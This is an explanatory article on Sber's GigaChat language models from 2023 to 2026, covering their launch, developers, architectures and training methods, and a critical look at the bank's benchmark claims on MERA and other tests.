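# Sber's GigaChat language models, 2023 to 2026

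## The 2023 launch and the people behind GigaChat

GigaChat is a family of large language models from Sber, and a chatbot that runs on them. Sber is the trading name of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in which the state holds half the shares plus one. Sber introduced GigaChat in April 2023 as a rival to OpenAI's ChatGPT and released the fourth generation in November 2026. The chatbot answers questions, writes and edits text, writes code and draws pictures.

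Sberbank has spent years trying to become a technology company. It dropped the word "bank" from its logo in 2020 and put money into cloud services and driverless cars, according to TechHQ's *Russia's biggest bank joins ChatGPT race with GigaChat*. In the Reuters report *Russia's Sberbank releases ChatGPT rival GigaChat*, Marrow linked the bank's spending on technology to an effort to make Russia less dependent on imports, which became urgent once Western governments cut exports and imposed sanctions over the war in Ukraine. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Sberbank Launches Own Version of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the sanctions also hurt the bank directly, with net profit falling by nearly 80% in 2022 after it lost access to the SWIFT payment system and left the European market.

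Sergey Markov, Sberbank's director for the development of AI technology, gave a more practical reason in *Эпоха разумных систем* ("The Age of Intelligent Systems"), a 2025 interview in the Belarusian science magazine Наука и инновации. He considered it an advantage that Sber is a large working business that wants AI tools for its own use and gives its researchers tasks.

### Language models in brief

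A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which can be whole common words or pieces of rarer ones. A model whose tokens suit English tends to cut Russian into more pieces, so the same sentence takes more computing in Russian. This is one reason Sber later designed its own set of tokens for Cyrillic text.

The parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. They usually start out random. The program guesses the next token in a real text, compares its guess with the actual token, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this many billions of times. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. A bigger model can learn more from its training text and costs more to run, but size alone does not determine how good it is.

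This first stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which can continue a text but may well follow a user's question with more questions. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, mostly by showing it examples of good answers. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by Mamedov, Kosarev and colleagues on the development team, explains that professional "AI trainers" at Sber check the sample dialogues and pick the best of several model answers.

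Sber has both sold access to its models through an API and published model parameters, also known as weights. With an API, the model stays on the developer's servers, and other companies' software sends it text and gets answers back. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with open weights, within the terms of its licence. Developers usually keep the training data private, so outsiders can't rebuild such a model.

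### The launch of 24 April 2023

Sber announced GigaChat on 24 April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At first, only invited testers could use it, and they had to sign up through a closed Telegram channel.

The bank mainly promoted GigaChat's Russian, telling reporters that it communicated more intelligently in the language than foreign models did. Marrow reported this as the bank's claim and cited no test result. www1.ru, a Russian news site, called it unsurprising that a Russian model would write better Russian. That is a reasonable guess, but foreign developers also train on Russian text, and a much larger model can be better at Russian even if Russian makes up only a small part of its training data. GigaChat's other selling point, image generation, was easier to check, and ChatGPT did not yet offer it.

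The chatbot ran on what Sber called NeONKA, short for "NEural Omnimodal Network with Knowledge-Awareness". Russian Search News described it as an ensemble of several models, although the name suggests a single network that handles every kind of material. One of the models was ruGPT-3.5, a text model with 13 billion parameters. Kandinsky 2.1, Sber's separate image generator, produced the pictures. Two years later, the Telegram bot still used a Kandinsky model to generate images.

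Two Sber teams, SberDevices and Sber AI, developed GigaChat with help from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow. They trained it on Christofari Neo, the bank's second supercomputer, according to Sharma in *Russia's Sberbank launches GigaChat to rival Microsoft's ChatGPT and Google's Bard*. Sberbank presented that machine in November 2021 and named it, like its predecessor Christofari, after the holder of the bank's first savings book. Both computers use processors from the American company Nvidia and predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

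Herman Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, presented GigaChat as "a breakthrough for the larger universe of Russian technology" and recommended it to students, researchers and hobbyists. He also called it "unique in its open architecture", contrasting Sber with foreign developers who kept their models closed. But in April 2023 the system was in a closed test, and Sber had only promised to publish one part of it, ruGPT-3.5. Sber released ruGPT-3.5 in July 2023 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. Until December 2024, it published none of the models that answered users in the chatbot.

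### The Russian models that came before

Before GigaChat, Sber built ruGPT-3, a Russian counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. The largest model in that line was ruGPT-3.5. Sber used it to train the first version of GigaChat, according to *ruGPT-3.5 13B* (2024), an entry on the public leaderboard of the Russian-language benchmark MERA.

According to the entry, 512 Nvidia V100 processors spent about 45 days making three passes through a dataset of 300 billion tokens. Then 200 of the newer A100 processors spent about 20 days on additional material, apparently the 100 gigabytes of code and legal documents that the entry lists. The older Christofari uses V100 chips and Christofari Neo uses A100s, so most of the training of GigaChat's text model probably took place on the older machine, despite what the launch announcement implied. The entry also gives the main dataset's size as 300 gigabytes,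 which is too small for 300 billion tokens, since a token of Russian text takes up several bytes.

ruGPT-3.5 was a weak foundation. It answered 24.6% of the questions correctly on a Russian version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing among four options would give 25%. Base models often do badly on such tests because they haven't been trained to answer questions, but that explains only part of the result. In a comparison by Mamedov and colleagues, ruGPT-3.5 had an overall MERA score of 0.213 out of 1, while Mistral 7B, a French base model about half the size with no special focus on Russian, had 0.404. These scores are for the base model and not the chatbot, which had been through post-training, but they suggest why Sber replaced the model within the year.

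### The first year

Sber opened GigaChat to the public on 5 September 2023. By the middle of the month, anyone could also use it through a Telegram bot without an invitation or a Sber account, www1.ru reported.

Sber announced a new model at its AI Journey conference on 23 November 2023. It had 29 billion parameters, more than twice as many as ruGPT-3.5. Sber's developers compared its answers with those of the old model and reported that quality had improved by 23% overall and by 25% on factual questions, according to TASS's *Sber announces new version of GigaChat service*. These percentages are hard to interpret because the announcement did not explain who judged the answers, how many there were, or what the 23% was a percentage of.

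Three weeks later, on 15 December 2023, Sber's developer site announced the first GigaChat Pro to clients as a more powerful version of the model. Clients could use it through the API, but Sber did not release the weights. By 25 December DeepPavlov, an open-source toolkit for building chatbots, had added GigaChat-Pro to its list of available models, which also included GigaChat-Plus, a model for long documents and call transcripts.

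Pro was very probably the product name for the 29-billion-parameter model. The timing fits, and the toolkit's description recommends Pro because it "follows instructions better and can perform more complex tasks", which is almost exactly what Sber had said of the new model in November.

Also in December, the chatbot became able to compose short pieces of music and songs from a text description. By February 2024 it had reportedly attracted more than 2.5 million users. That is a running total, so it doesn't show how many people used GigaChat regularly.

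### The social studies exam

At the November conference Sber also announced that the new model had passed the social studies paper of the Unified State Exam, which Russian pupils take at the end of school and universities use for admission. The paper covers economics, law and social science. GigaChat scored 67 out of 100. University applicants needed at least 45, and the average in 2023 was 56.4.

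HSE University's *Specialists from the HSE Institute of Education Confirm GigaChat's Erudition* describes the procedure. Sber ran the experiment jointly with HSE, a large university in Moscow. The team took tasks for the 2024 exam from the website of the federal institute that publishes them, and made sure beforehand that they were not in the model's pre-training data. An independent expert from HSE marked the answers, and a commission from the university's Institute of Education then checked them, including the written responses to the open questions. Evgeniy Terentev, the institute's director, said the experts worked independently of Sber's researchers and marked the answers as they would a school leaver's.

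Because outsiders marked the answers, it is hard to dismiss the 67 points as the bank flattering its own model. The model could evidently write acceptable answers to questions in Russian about Russian law and society, at the level of a somewhat better than average candidate.

It is doubtful that the result generalizes far, because it comes from one subject and one set of tasks. The average of 56.4 is for pupils who sat the 2023 papers under exam conditions, while GigaChat answered published tasks for 2024. HSE mentions checking the pre-training data but not the post-training data. Even if a check found none of the tasks, the data could still contain close variants, which are common in exam-preparation material. No other language model took the test, so the score cannot support the claim that GigaChat handles Russian better than its foreign rivals.

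Denis Filippov, the Sberbank vice-president who presented the result, concluded more broadly that the model "has a good sense of morality issues". But a model can do well on this kind of exam by knowing what answers the examiners expect, and still give users bad advice.

Sber planned to let others repeat the experiment with a script that would run any user's copy of the test through GigaChat at the press of a button. A later exam at Skoltech, a technical institute in Moscow, dealt better with the problem of familiar questions because professors prepared 500 multiple-choice questions in computer science themselves. Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026) reports that the model got 76.9% of them right. The commission gave GigaChat an overall grade of 4, or "good".

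### Who runs the programme

Gref is the public face of GigaChat and makes the final decisions on it inside the bank. He is a former minister of economic development under Vladimir Putin and was still the bank's chief executive in 2026. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of the executive board as of 2025, has also spoken regularly in public about the bank's AI plans. Andrey Belevtsev, a senior vice-president, worked more closely on the models, and the team thanked him in its 2025 paper for "strategic guidance" that helped shape the project. In 2023, Filippov was responsible for the products around Salut, the bank's voice assistant, which was to be among the first to use the new model.

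The models' developers work at SaluteDevices, the Sber company formerly called SberDevices. The published version of the paper by Mamedov and colleagues has 33 authors and includes a list of who did what as of June 2025. Fedor Minkin is the only person listed under administration and supervision. He was also the last-named author, often the senior researcher's place, on a July 2026 paper about GigaChat's audio model, so he was evidently still with the project then.

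Valentin Mamedov, the first author, carried out the pre-training with Gregory Leleytner and Evgenii Kosarev. The list does not name a head of that group. The largest group by far, with 15 people, or almost half the authors, prepared the data for post-training. Its size gives an idea of how much of the work on a chatbot goes into examples of good answers.

Markov's role is less clear. The paper thanks Markov and the research and development team for feedback and contributions "during the early stages", which sounds as if Markov helped at the start and moved on. But in December 2025, Наука и инновации introduced Markov as the person who directs research on GigaChat and Kandinsky at Sberbank. Both can be true if the bank's research arm works alongside the team at SaluteDevices, though the paper credits Minkin with the day-to-day supervision.

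In June 2025, Alena Fenogenova shared the evaluation role with three colleagues and was the only person named for supervising and coordinating research. She is also the first author, and Markov the last, of the 2024 paper that introduced MERA, the benchmark Sber cites most often for GigaChat. Some of the people who develop and test GigaChat therefore also designed the benchmark. This overlap is fairly common in a small research community and does not mean that the scores are wrong, but it makes a high place on MERA weaker evidence than the same result on a benchmark from people with no stake in the model.

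## From GigaChat MAX to GigaChat 2.0: the models and the benchmark claims, 2024 to mid-2025

GigaChat MAX succeeded GigaChat Pro as Sber's flagship model, and the team entered it on the MERA leaderboard on 24 October 2024. A day later, www1.ru's *AI service now possesses higher quality expert knowledge in various fields* (2024) reported the release and the developers' claim that new training data had improved the model's answers in economics, law and medicine. Sber released the model while it was still training, and the team's post from that autumn, which appeared in English as prog.world's *GigaChat MAX*, described an intermediate result.

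In December, Sber released GigaChat-20B-A3B, or GigaChat-A3B for short, the first of the chatbot's own models with open weights. It has 20 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. According to MERA's *GigaChat-20B-A3B* (2024), the weights were already online when the team submitted its results on 13 December.

Sber announced GigaChat 2.0 on 13 March 2025 in three sizes: Lite, Pro and MAX. Business customers got it first, through the API or on their own servers. A month later Sber opened it to everyone, as www1.ru's *Sber launches updated GigaChat 2.0 neural network for all users* (2025) reported. The longest possible query grew from about 48 pages of text to nearly 200. Sber also said that each new model roughly matched the old one a size above it, with the new Pro as good as the old MAX. The MERA scores support this. The new Pro scored 0.649 out of 1, compared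 with 0.588 for the October MAX, and the new Lite scored 0.541, about the same as the old Pro.

### How big was MAX?

Sber disclosed little about its closed models. In MERA's *GigaChat Max* (2024), the team called MAX the largest model in the family but did not state its parameter count and left the fields for training method and data empty. The entry for GigaChat 2 MAX is no more informative. The last closed model with a stated size was the old Pro, which had 30 billion parameters in July 2024, according to MERA's *GigaChat-Pro* (2024).

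Dubow (2025) wrote in *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language*, an opinion piece for The Moscow Times, that GigaChat MAX had 20 billion parameters and a context window of 131,000 tokens, and that it was based on code from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

Dubow almost certainly mistook the open model for MAX. Both numbers match GigaChat-A3B exactly, and a MAX with 20 billion parameters would have been smaller than the old Pro. Dubow also wrote that the developers expected MAX to overtake Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, after more training. That goal makes much more sense for the open model than for a flagship. GitVerse's *GigaChat*, the notes that accompany the open weights, compares the open model with Gemma 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Dubow's figure of 80% on MMLU does seem to belong to MAX, because the open model scores only about 65% on that test in English and 60% in Russian.

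The remark about DeepSeek's code is right for the open model. The page for ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists files named modelling_deepseek.py and configuration_deepseek.py. These files define how a model's layers fit together and contain no learned parameters. A developer can use them and still train a model from scratch, so they don't settle the later dispute over DeepSeek's weights. Sber has not published the code for MAX, and Dubow's article offers no separate evidence about it.

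Dubow's main argument, that Russian models trailed American ones even in Russian, still holds despite the mix-up. When the article appeared, the best MAX score on MERA was 0.588, compared with 0.642 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Mixture of experts in the open model

*GigaChat Family* describes GigaChat-A3B in much more detail. The model has 28 layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every token draw on the tokens before it, then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. In a "dense" model, every token passes through the whole block. A mixture of experts instead has many smaller blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

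A token arrives at the layer as a list of numbers, *x*. A small component called the router computes a score for each of the layer's 64 routed experts. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the rest do nothing. Two further experts, the shared ones, process every token, so the routed experts needn't all learn the same basics. The layer then adds up the results:

$$y = S_1(x) + S_2(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

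Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the shared experts, *T* is the set of routed experts that the router selected, and *g*ᵢ is the score that weights the output of expert *E*ᵢ. A separate router selects the routed experts in the next layer.

Each token therefore uses about 3.3 billion of the 20 billion parameters. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. In the team's own experiments, the design doubled training speed and cut response delay by 40% compared with dense models such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

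The router learns together with the experts. If it sends too many tokens to a few experts early on, they get most of the training and the others hardly improve. The team tracked how evenly the tokens were spread and added a penalty for uneven use. The imbalance in the first layer was bad enough that they used an ordinary feed-forward block there instead.

The experts came to specialize. When the developers recorded which experts the router chose for different texts, the texts fell into groups such as sport, cooking, biology and programming. When they made the router prefer the "sport" experts, the model wrote about sport, though they warn that this can make its writing worse in general.

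### Training data and tokens

GigaChat-A3B's main training run used 9.5 trillion tokens. The largest source was web text, and the rest came from books and academic articles, program code, and a small amount of synthetic mathematics and code. The run went through the program code between five and six times. The published breakdown adds up to only about 8.3 trillion tokens, and Mamedov and colleagues do not explain the difference.

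Sber presents the GigaChat family as designed specifically for Russian, but about 64% of the web data is English and only 26% Russian. Russian had more influence on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The team made more than a hundred candidate tokenizers with different mixtures of languages and code. The one with the best average fits 4.18 characters of Russian into a token, compared with 3.40 for GPT-4o's tokenizer and 2.04 for the older GPT-4's. It therefore needs about half as many tokens as GPT-4's for the same Russian text. GPT-4o's tokenizer is more efficient for English and for the programming languages in the comparison.

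Despite its efficiency, the open GigaChat-A3B was not the best model of its class in Russian. It was trained from scratch and scored 0.512 on MERA after post-training, while RuadaptQwen2.5-7B, a Russian adaptation of a Chinese model, scored 0.536 using about twice as many parameters per token.

### The change to preference optimization

For version 1.5 of the open chat model, the team modified direct preference optimization (DPO), a common post-training method. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy, the reference model. Let *r*_w be the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the trained model gives to the better answer, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. Let *r*_l be the same quantity for the worse answer. Training then minimizes

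$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w - r_l)\big)$$

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect.

This formula depends only on the gap between the two answers. The model can reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the worse one falls faster. The lost probability then shifts to other answers, which nobody has checked. Mamedov and colleagues blame this focus on the gap for hallucinations and unstable training. They also point to openings that the two answers share, which contribute equally to *r*_w and *r*_l and cancel out, so the loss does nothing to keep them likely.

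The team's version, in the same notation, is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta_w r_w - \beta_l r_l) + r_w$$

The better and the worse answer now have separate weights. If β_w is larger than β_l, an opening shared by both answers no longer cancels out, and making it more likely reduces the loss. The last term, which the developers call a negative log-likelihood term relative to the reference model, should directly keep the probability of the better answer from falling.

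But a negative log-likelihood would be −*r*_w, and the paper has a plus sign. Since training reduces the loss, the last term as printed lowers the probability of the better answer. The first term raises that probability with a strength of at most β_w, while the last term lowers it with a strength of 1. For any β_w below 1 (values around 0.1 are common), the last term is always stronger and the loss can fall without limit.

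The plus sign is most likely a misprint, because training on that formula should have made the model much worse, and version 1.5 was not much worse than its predecessor. It followed instructions slightly better (0.433 against 0.411 on the IFEval test) and wrote slightly better code, but its score on the MATH test fell from 0.462 to 0.393. Its overall MERA score hardly changed.

### How MERA works

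The version of MERA that Sber used in March 2025 had 23 tasks. The score was the unweighted average of the results on the 15 tasks with secret answers. The other eight tasks were diagnostic. On one of these, a hate-speech task, GigaChat 2 MAX did worse than the small open model, possibly because the API's censorship filter blocked some answers.

A model's developers run the test themselves. They download the questions and the evaluation code, which they must run without changing the prompts, and upload the model's answers for automatic scoring. The administrators and a council of experts review each submission before it can appear on the public leaderboard. These steps make it hard to invent a score, but the organizers can't see how a closed model produced its answers.

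MERA's maintainers describe it as an independent benchmark run jointly by researchers from industry and academia. The AI Alliance, a Russian industry association, counts it among its own benchmarks. Besides Alena Fenogenova and Sergey Markov, *MERA*, by Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, lists another author with ties to GigaChat, Nikita Savushkin. By June 2025 he was preparing GigaChat's post-training data, the material that teaches the model to answer questions. These ties make "independent" too strong a word for the benchmark.

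### The claim to first place

In its English announcement of 13 March 2025, carried by IANS as *Sber presents new neural network GigaChat 2.0*, Sber said that GigaChat 2 MAX "ranks first among AI models" on "the independent MERA benchmark". www1.ru's *Sber Launches GigaChat 2.0* (2025) reported more loosely that the model held "a leading position".

In the team's own paper a few months later, three foreign models ranked above GigaChat. The table gives the overall scores and the scores on four of the tasks. In ruModAr, the model sees a few sums that follow an altered rule and must apply the rule to a new one. The exam tasks come from the Unified State Exam in Russian. RWSD tests whether a model can tell which noun a word refers to, and MaMuRAMu tests knowledge of academic and professional subjects.

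| | Overall | ruModAr | Exam tasks | RWSD | MaMuRAMu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.852 | 0.942 | 0.701 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.682 | 0.919 | 0.536 | 0.788 | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.677 | 0.718 | 0.499 | 0.612 | 0.882 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.675 | 0.707 | 0.433 | 0.627 | 0.868 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 0.670 | 0.963 | 0.581 | 0.642 | 0.864 |
| GPT-4o | 0.642 | 0.729 | 0.457 | 0.496 | 0.874 |

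The claim may still have been true when it was made. The team submitted its results on 12 March, according to MERA's *GigaChat 2 Max* (2025). The Russian site llmarena.ru added Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to the leaderboard on 18 March, according to MERA's *Gemini 1.5 Pro* (2025). It is unclear when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 joined. At best, GigaChat 2 MAX ranked first among the models already entered, and by April it was seventh.

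The top scores are close. Claude's lead of 0.012 comes mostly from RWSD. GigaChat's result on the exam tasks is impressive because those tasks test the Russian taught in schools.

GigaChat 2 MAX's lead on ruModAr is more suspect. Even the small open model scores 0.853 on this task, well above GPT-4o. Its base version scores only 0.608, so most of the advantage appeared in post-training. The team may have trained its models on similar exercises. MERA's rules would allow that, because they only forbid training on the test questions, but it would make the result less informative about general ability. Without ruModAr, GigaChat 2 MAX would still lead GPT-4o, 0.650 to 0.636, but it would trail Gemini 1.5 Pro by 0.023 instead of 0.005.

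Sber also said that GigaChat 2 MAX answered factual questions in Russian better than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The MERA results don't support this. GigaChat 2 MAX trailed both models on MaMuRAMu. On CheGeKa, a set of Russian quiz-show questions, it scored 0.414, while MERA's *GPT4o* (2024) gives GPT-4o 0.553. The October version of MAX scored higher, at 0.469.

### Clark's doubts about the coding score

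In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor that makes Claude, judged the family more harshly in *Import AI 417*. Clark found the MERA scores believable but distrusted the closed models' results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The open model solved 37.8% of them and GigaChat 2 MAX 87.1%, which Clark called "an improbably big jump".

Size alone does not explain the jump well. In the same comparison, Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model with only 7 billion parameters, solved 85.4%. GigaChat 2 Pro, which Sber describes as less demanding to run than MAX, scored 91.5%, beating MAX. A score near 90% was therefore not exceptional for a model in early 2025. The open model's score was unusually low, and code made up only 4% of its post-training examples.

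The history of MAX also suggests that training made much of the difference. On MERA's Russian version of HumanEval, the October MAX solved 18.4% of the problems at the first attempt, and GigaChat 2 MAX solved 50.2%. Sber has not said whether it enlarged the model in those five months, and the sampling settings differed slightly. But the improvement was real, since MERA's own team got 53% when it ran GigaChat 2 MAX in July 2025, according to MERA's *GigaChat 2 Max* (2025).

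These percentages are not comparable with the English ones. Even Claude Opus 4.6, a much later model, solved 46.2% of the Russian problems on the first attempt (MERA, *Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026). On RealCode, another MERA programming task, Claude led 50.1% to 33.2%.

So the jump is plausible but still open to doubt, because OpenAI published HumanEval with its solutions in 2021, and a model trained on them can score well without being good at programming. Mamedov and colleagues concede that, because the training datasets are closed, the proprietary models' results "cannot be independently replicated or verified". Outsiders can test the model through the API, as MERA's team did, but they can't check what it was trained on.

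Clark concluded more broadly that Russia would not compete at the frontier if GigaChat was typical of Russian models. The narrow gap on MERA seems to contradict this, but the developers list the lack of advanced reasoning as a limitation and name DeepSeek R1 as a model that has it. R1 came out in January 2025, two months before GigaChat 2.0. In Wizwand's *Advanced Reasoning on ruMATH-500*, a collection of published results on mathematics problems in Russian, R1 scores 97.2% and GigaChat 2 MAX 70.2%. GPT-4o scores 76.6% and DeepSeek V3 88.2%, which is also evidence against Sber's claim that its model was better than both in the exact sciences.

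## The open-weight flagships, GigaChat 3 to GigaChat 4: November 2025 to November 2026

In November 2025 Sber began publishing the weights of its flagship models. The first, GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, has 702 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as the open model of 2024. Sber released it with a much smaller model, Lightning. Three more flagships followed over the next year. All of these models, like the 2024 one, are mixtures of experts.

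| Model | Released | Parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | November 2025 | 702 billion | 36 billion |
| GigaChat 3 Lightning | November 2025 | 10 billion | 1.8 billion |
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | March 2026 | 702 billion | 36 billion |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | July 2026 | 432 billion | 28 billion |
| GigaChat 4 | November 2026 | 708 billion | 41 billion |
| GigaChat 4 37B | November 2026 | 37 billion | 4 billion |

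GigaChat 3, 3.1 and the large GigaChat 4 have the permissive MIT licence, but GigaChat 4 37B has a more restrictive one. It limits individuals to personal research and hobby use, according to *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026). Few hobbyists could run the large GigaChat 4 instead, because even its compact version needs 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

### The preview and its place on MERA

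According to Mid-East.info, Sber was still training Ultra Preview when it announced that the model ranked first on MERA and surpassed DeepSeek V3.1 in overall quality in Russian. The team's release notes, salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, give it a MERA score of 0.683, compared with 0.663 for GigaChat 2 MAX. Ultra Preview narrowly beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had led the team's own comparison earlier in the year with 0.682.

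The model card for the preview's successor, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, made the preview look weaker. The preview scored lower than the older GigaChat 2 MAX on all four of the card's "arena" tests, in which a judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. It averaged 43.6 on these tests, against 59.1 for GigaChat 2 MAX. However, it scored higher on seven of the ten conventional tests given to both models.

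The likely reason is that the preview lacked a full stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO affects how a model writes more than what it knows. An arena judge sees the whole answer, while MERA mostly checks whether it is correct.

The card's scores also give reason to doubt the comparison with DeepSeek. The card has none for V3.1, but the preview trailed the older V3-0324 on a Russian version of MMLU (0.791 against 0.839) and on RuBQ, a set of factual questions in Russian (0.763 against 0.787). The preview led by 0.006 on MERA.

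The team claimed that Lightning matched the quality of Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model. The claim is fair for general knowledge in Russian, where Lightning scored 68% on MMLU and Qwen 60%. But Qwen scored higher on seven of the ten tests in the team's table, including MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where it got 88.8% and Lightning 70.0%.

### How GigaChat 3 saves memory and time

Like DeepSeek V3, both GigaChat 3 models combine two techniques. The first saves memory. To write a new token, the attention step needs two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which helps determine that token's relevance, and a value, which holds what it contributes. The program stores them in the "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation, the cache fills much of the processors' memory, and reading it slows down each new token.

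Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one short list per token instead. In outline, if *x*ₜ is the list of numbers that represents token *t* in some layer, the model computes

$$c_t = W_c x_t, \qquad k_t = W_k c_t, \qquad v_t = W_v c_t$$

and keeps only *c*ₜ in the cache. The matrices *W*ₖ and *W*ᵥ, which it learns in training, turn *c*ₜ back into keys and values when attention needs them. The cache shrinks at the price of some extra multiplication.

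Multi-token prediction (MTP) speeds up text generation. A language model normally runs once for every token it writes, and the processors spend much of each run fetching parameters from memory. With MTP, a small extra component (a head) also predicts the token after next. The main model checks this prediction in its next run, while it works on the token that follows. If the prediction is right, that run yields two tokens; if not, the program discards it and loses little time. If a prediction is right with probability *p*, a run yields 1 + *p* tokens on average. In the team's measurements, MTP raised Lightning's output from 234 to 334 tokens a second, a gain of 42%.

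### GigaChat 3.1

GigaChat 3.1 kept the preview's size and added the missing DPO stage. The team took the pairs of answers for this stage from the preview's behaviour, so that training would target mistakes the model had made. The team ran the stage in FP8, which stores each number in eight bits instead of the usual 16, halving the memory needed for the parameters.

The arena average rose from 43.6 to 81.6, above the 74.4 for DeepSeek V3-0324, which was then about a year old. The MERA score also rose, to 0.712, but it was no longer the highest, and MERA has since listed 3.1 Ultra in 22nd place. MEXC's *Sber Unveils GigaChat, an AI Assistant of the New Generation* (2026) reported that Sber made the Ultra flagship the basis of its public chatbot in late March 2026.

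Programming hardly improved. On RealCode, one of the tasks in MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), the model scored 34.9%, compared with 33.2% for GigaChat 2 MAX.

### GigaChat 3.5 and linear attention

Mitchell (2026), in *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*, says that 3.5 was released in early July and is designed for coding, mathematics, long documents and multi-step tasks. The model is about 40% smaller than 3.1 and uses a different kind of attention in some layers.

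MLA shortens the entry for each token, but the cache still grows with the text. Linear attention replaces it with a table of fixed size. In Gated DeltaNet, the version that 3.5 uses, each token updates the table *S* and then reads from it:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The number αₜ, between 0 and 1, lets old content fade. The part in brackets removes some of what the table already held under the key *k*ₜ, and the next term writes the new value *v*ₜ there. The number βₜ sets the strength of both steps. The query *q*ₜ then retrieves the output *o*ₜ. Memory and work per token stay the same whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million.

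A table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so the developers kept MLA in the other layers. On the model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, they report that the mixture cuts the KV cache per token to about a quarter and raises output by about 20%. They also added a second MTP head. One head makes the model about 1.5 times as fast and two make it up to 2.2 times as fast.

The card compares the model with GigaChat 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 15 tests. SWE-bench Verified measures how well a model fixes real bugs in software projects. Terminal-Bench measures how well it carries out tasks through a command line, and TAU2-bench measures how well it handles customers' requests using software tools.

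| | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERA | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| TAU2-bench | 41.9 | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| Average of all 15 | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

The fall on MERA is striking because Sber had used that benchmark for years to show that its models were good. But 3.5's RuBQ score rose from 76.1 to 81.0, so the fall doesn't mean that it was worse in Russian generally. More likely, the team focused on tasks with tools and code and accepted a loss elsewhere.

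The average supports the team's statement that 3.5 is comparable to DeepSeek V3.2, a larger model. Without Terminal-Bench, the two would be practically level. The gain in mathematics is less certain, because 3.1's own model card reported 89.2 on MATH-500, which is higher than 3.5's score here. The team must have changed how it ran the test.

Arena scores changed even more between the two cards. On one Russian arena, 3.1 Ultra scores 70.9 on its own card and 38.2 on the card for 3.5, where the opponent is GPT-5. In a Telegram post, the GigaChat team said that 3.5 won 68.7% of its comparisons with GPT-5 across four arenas, as judged by the language model MiniMax-M2.7. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 68.1% on the same arenas. These percentages don't show whether both models wrote better answers than GPT-5 or the judge model favored their style.

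### GigaChat 4

Sber presented GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026 at its AI Journey conference. It described the model mainly as an agent that plans a task, uses tools such as search and program code, checks the result and corrects mistakes. CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026) reported the bank's claim that the model can work in the background for several hours. In its press release, which the Pskov news agency ПАИ published as *Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (2026), Sber also promised that the model would be 40% faster than the previous version and among the leading open models.

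The model has 48 linear-attention layers and 16 with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which uses only the most relevant earlier tokens. It can take in just over a million tokens at once, four times as many as 3.5. It can answer immediately or reason first, while 3.5 needed a separate model for each.

The scores in Sber's technical report show a large advance in programming. Antipov (2026) reports in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* that GigaChat 4 solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 64.7% for 3.5 Ultra. The model card for 3.5 Ultra lists 42.6%, but it describes the version that answers immediately, so 64.7% is probably the reasoning version's score.

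Sber supported the claim about hours of work mostly with demonstrations. In one, the model took a single request, wrote a simulated operating system with user accounts and a file manager, and installed it on a server. Sber said the model can go through more than a hundred steps when it builds a game or an app. Such examples show that the model can complete long tasks, but they don't show how often it fails.

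DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, is better evidence on that point. Faisal reports that GigaChat 4 scored 35.4% on it, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a leading Chinese model, scored 74.3%. GigaChat 4 may well be able to keep working for hours, but it is much less reliable than DeepSeek's model on long programming tasks.

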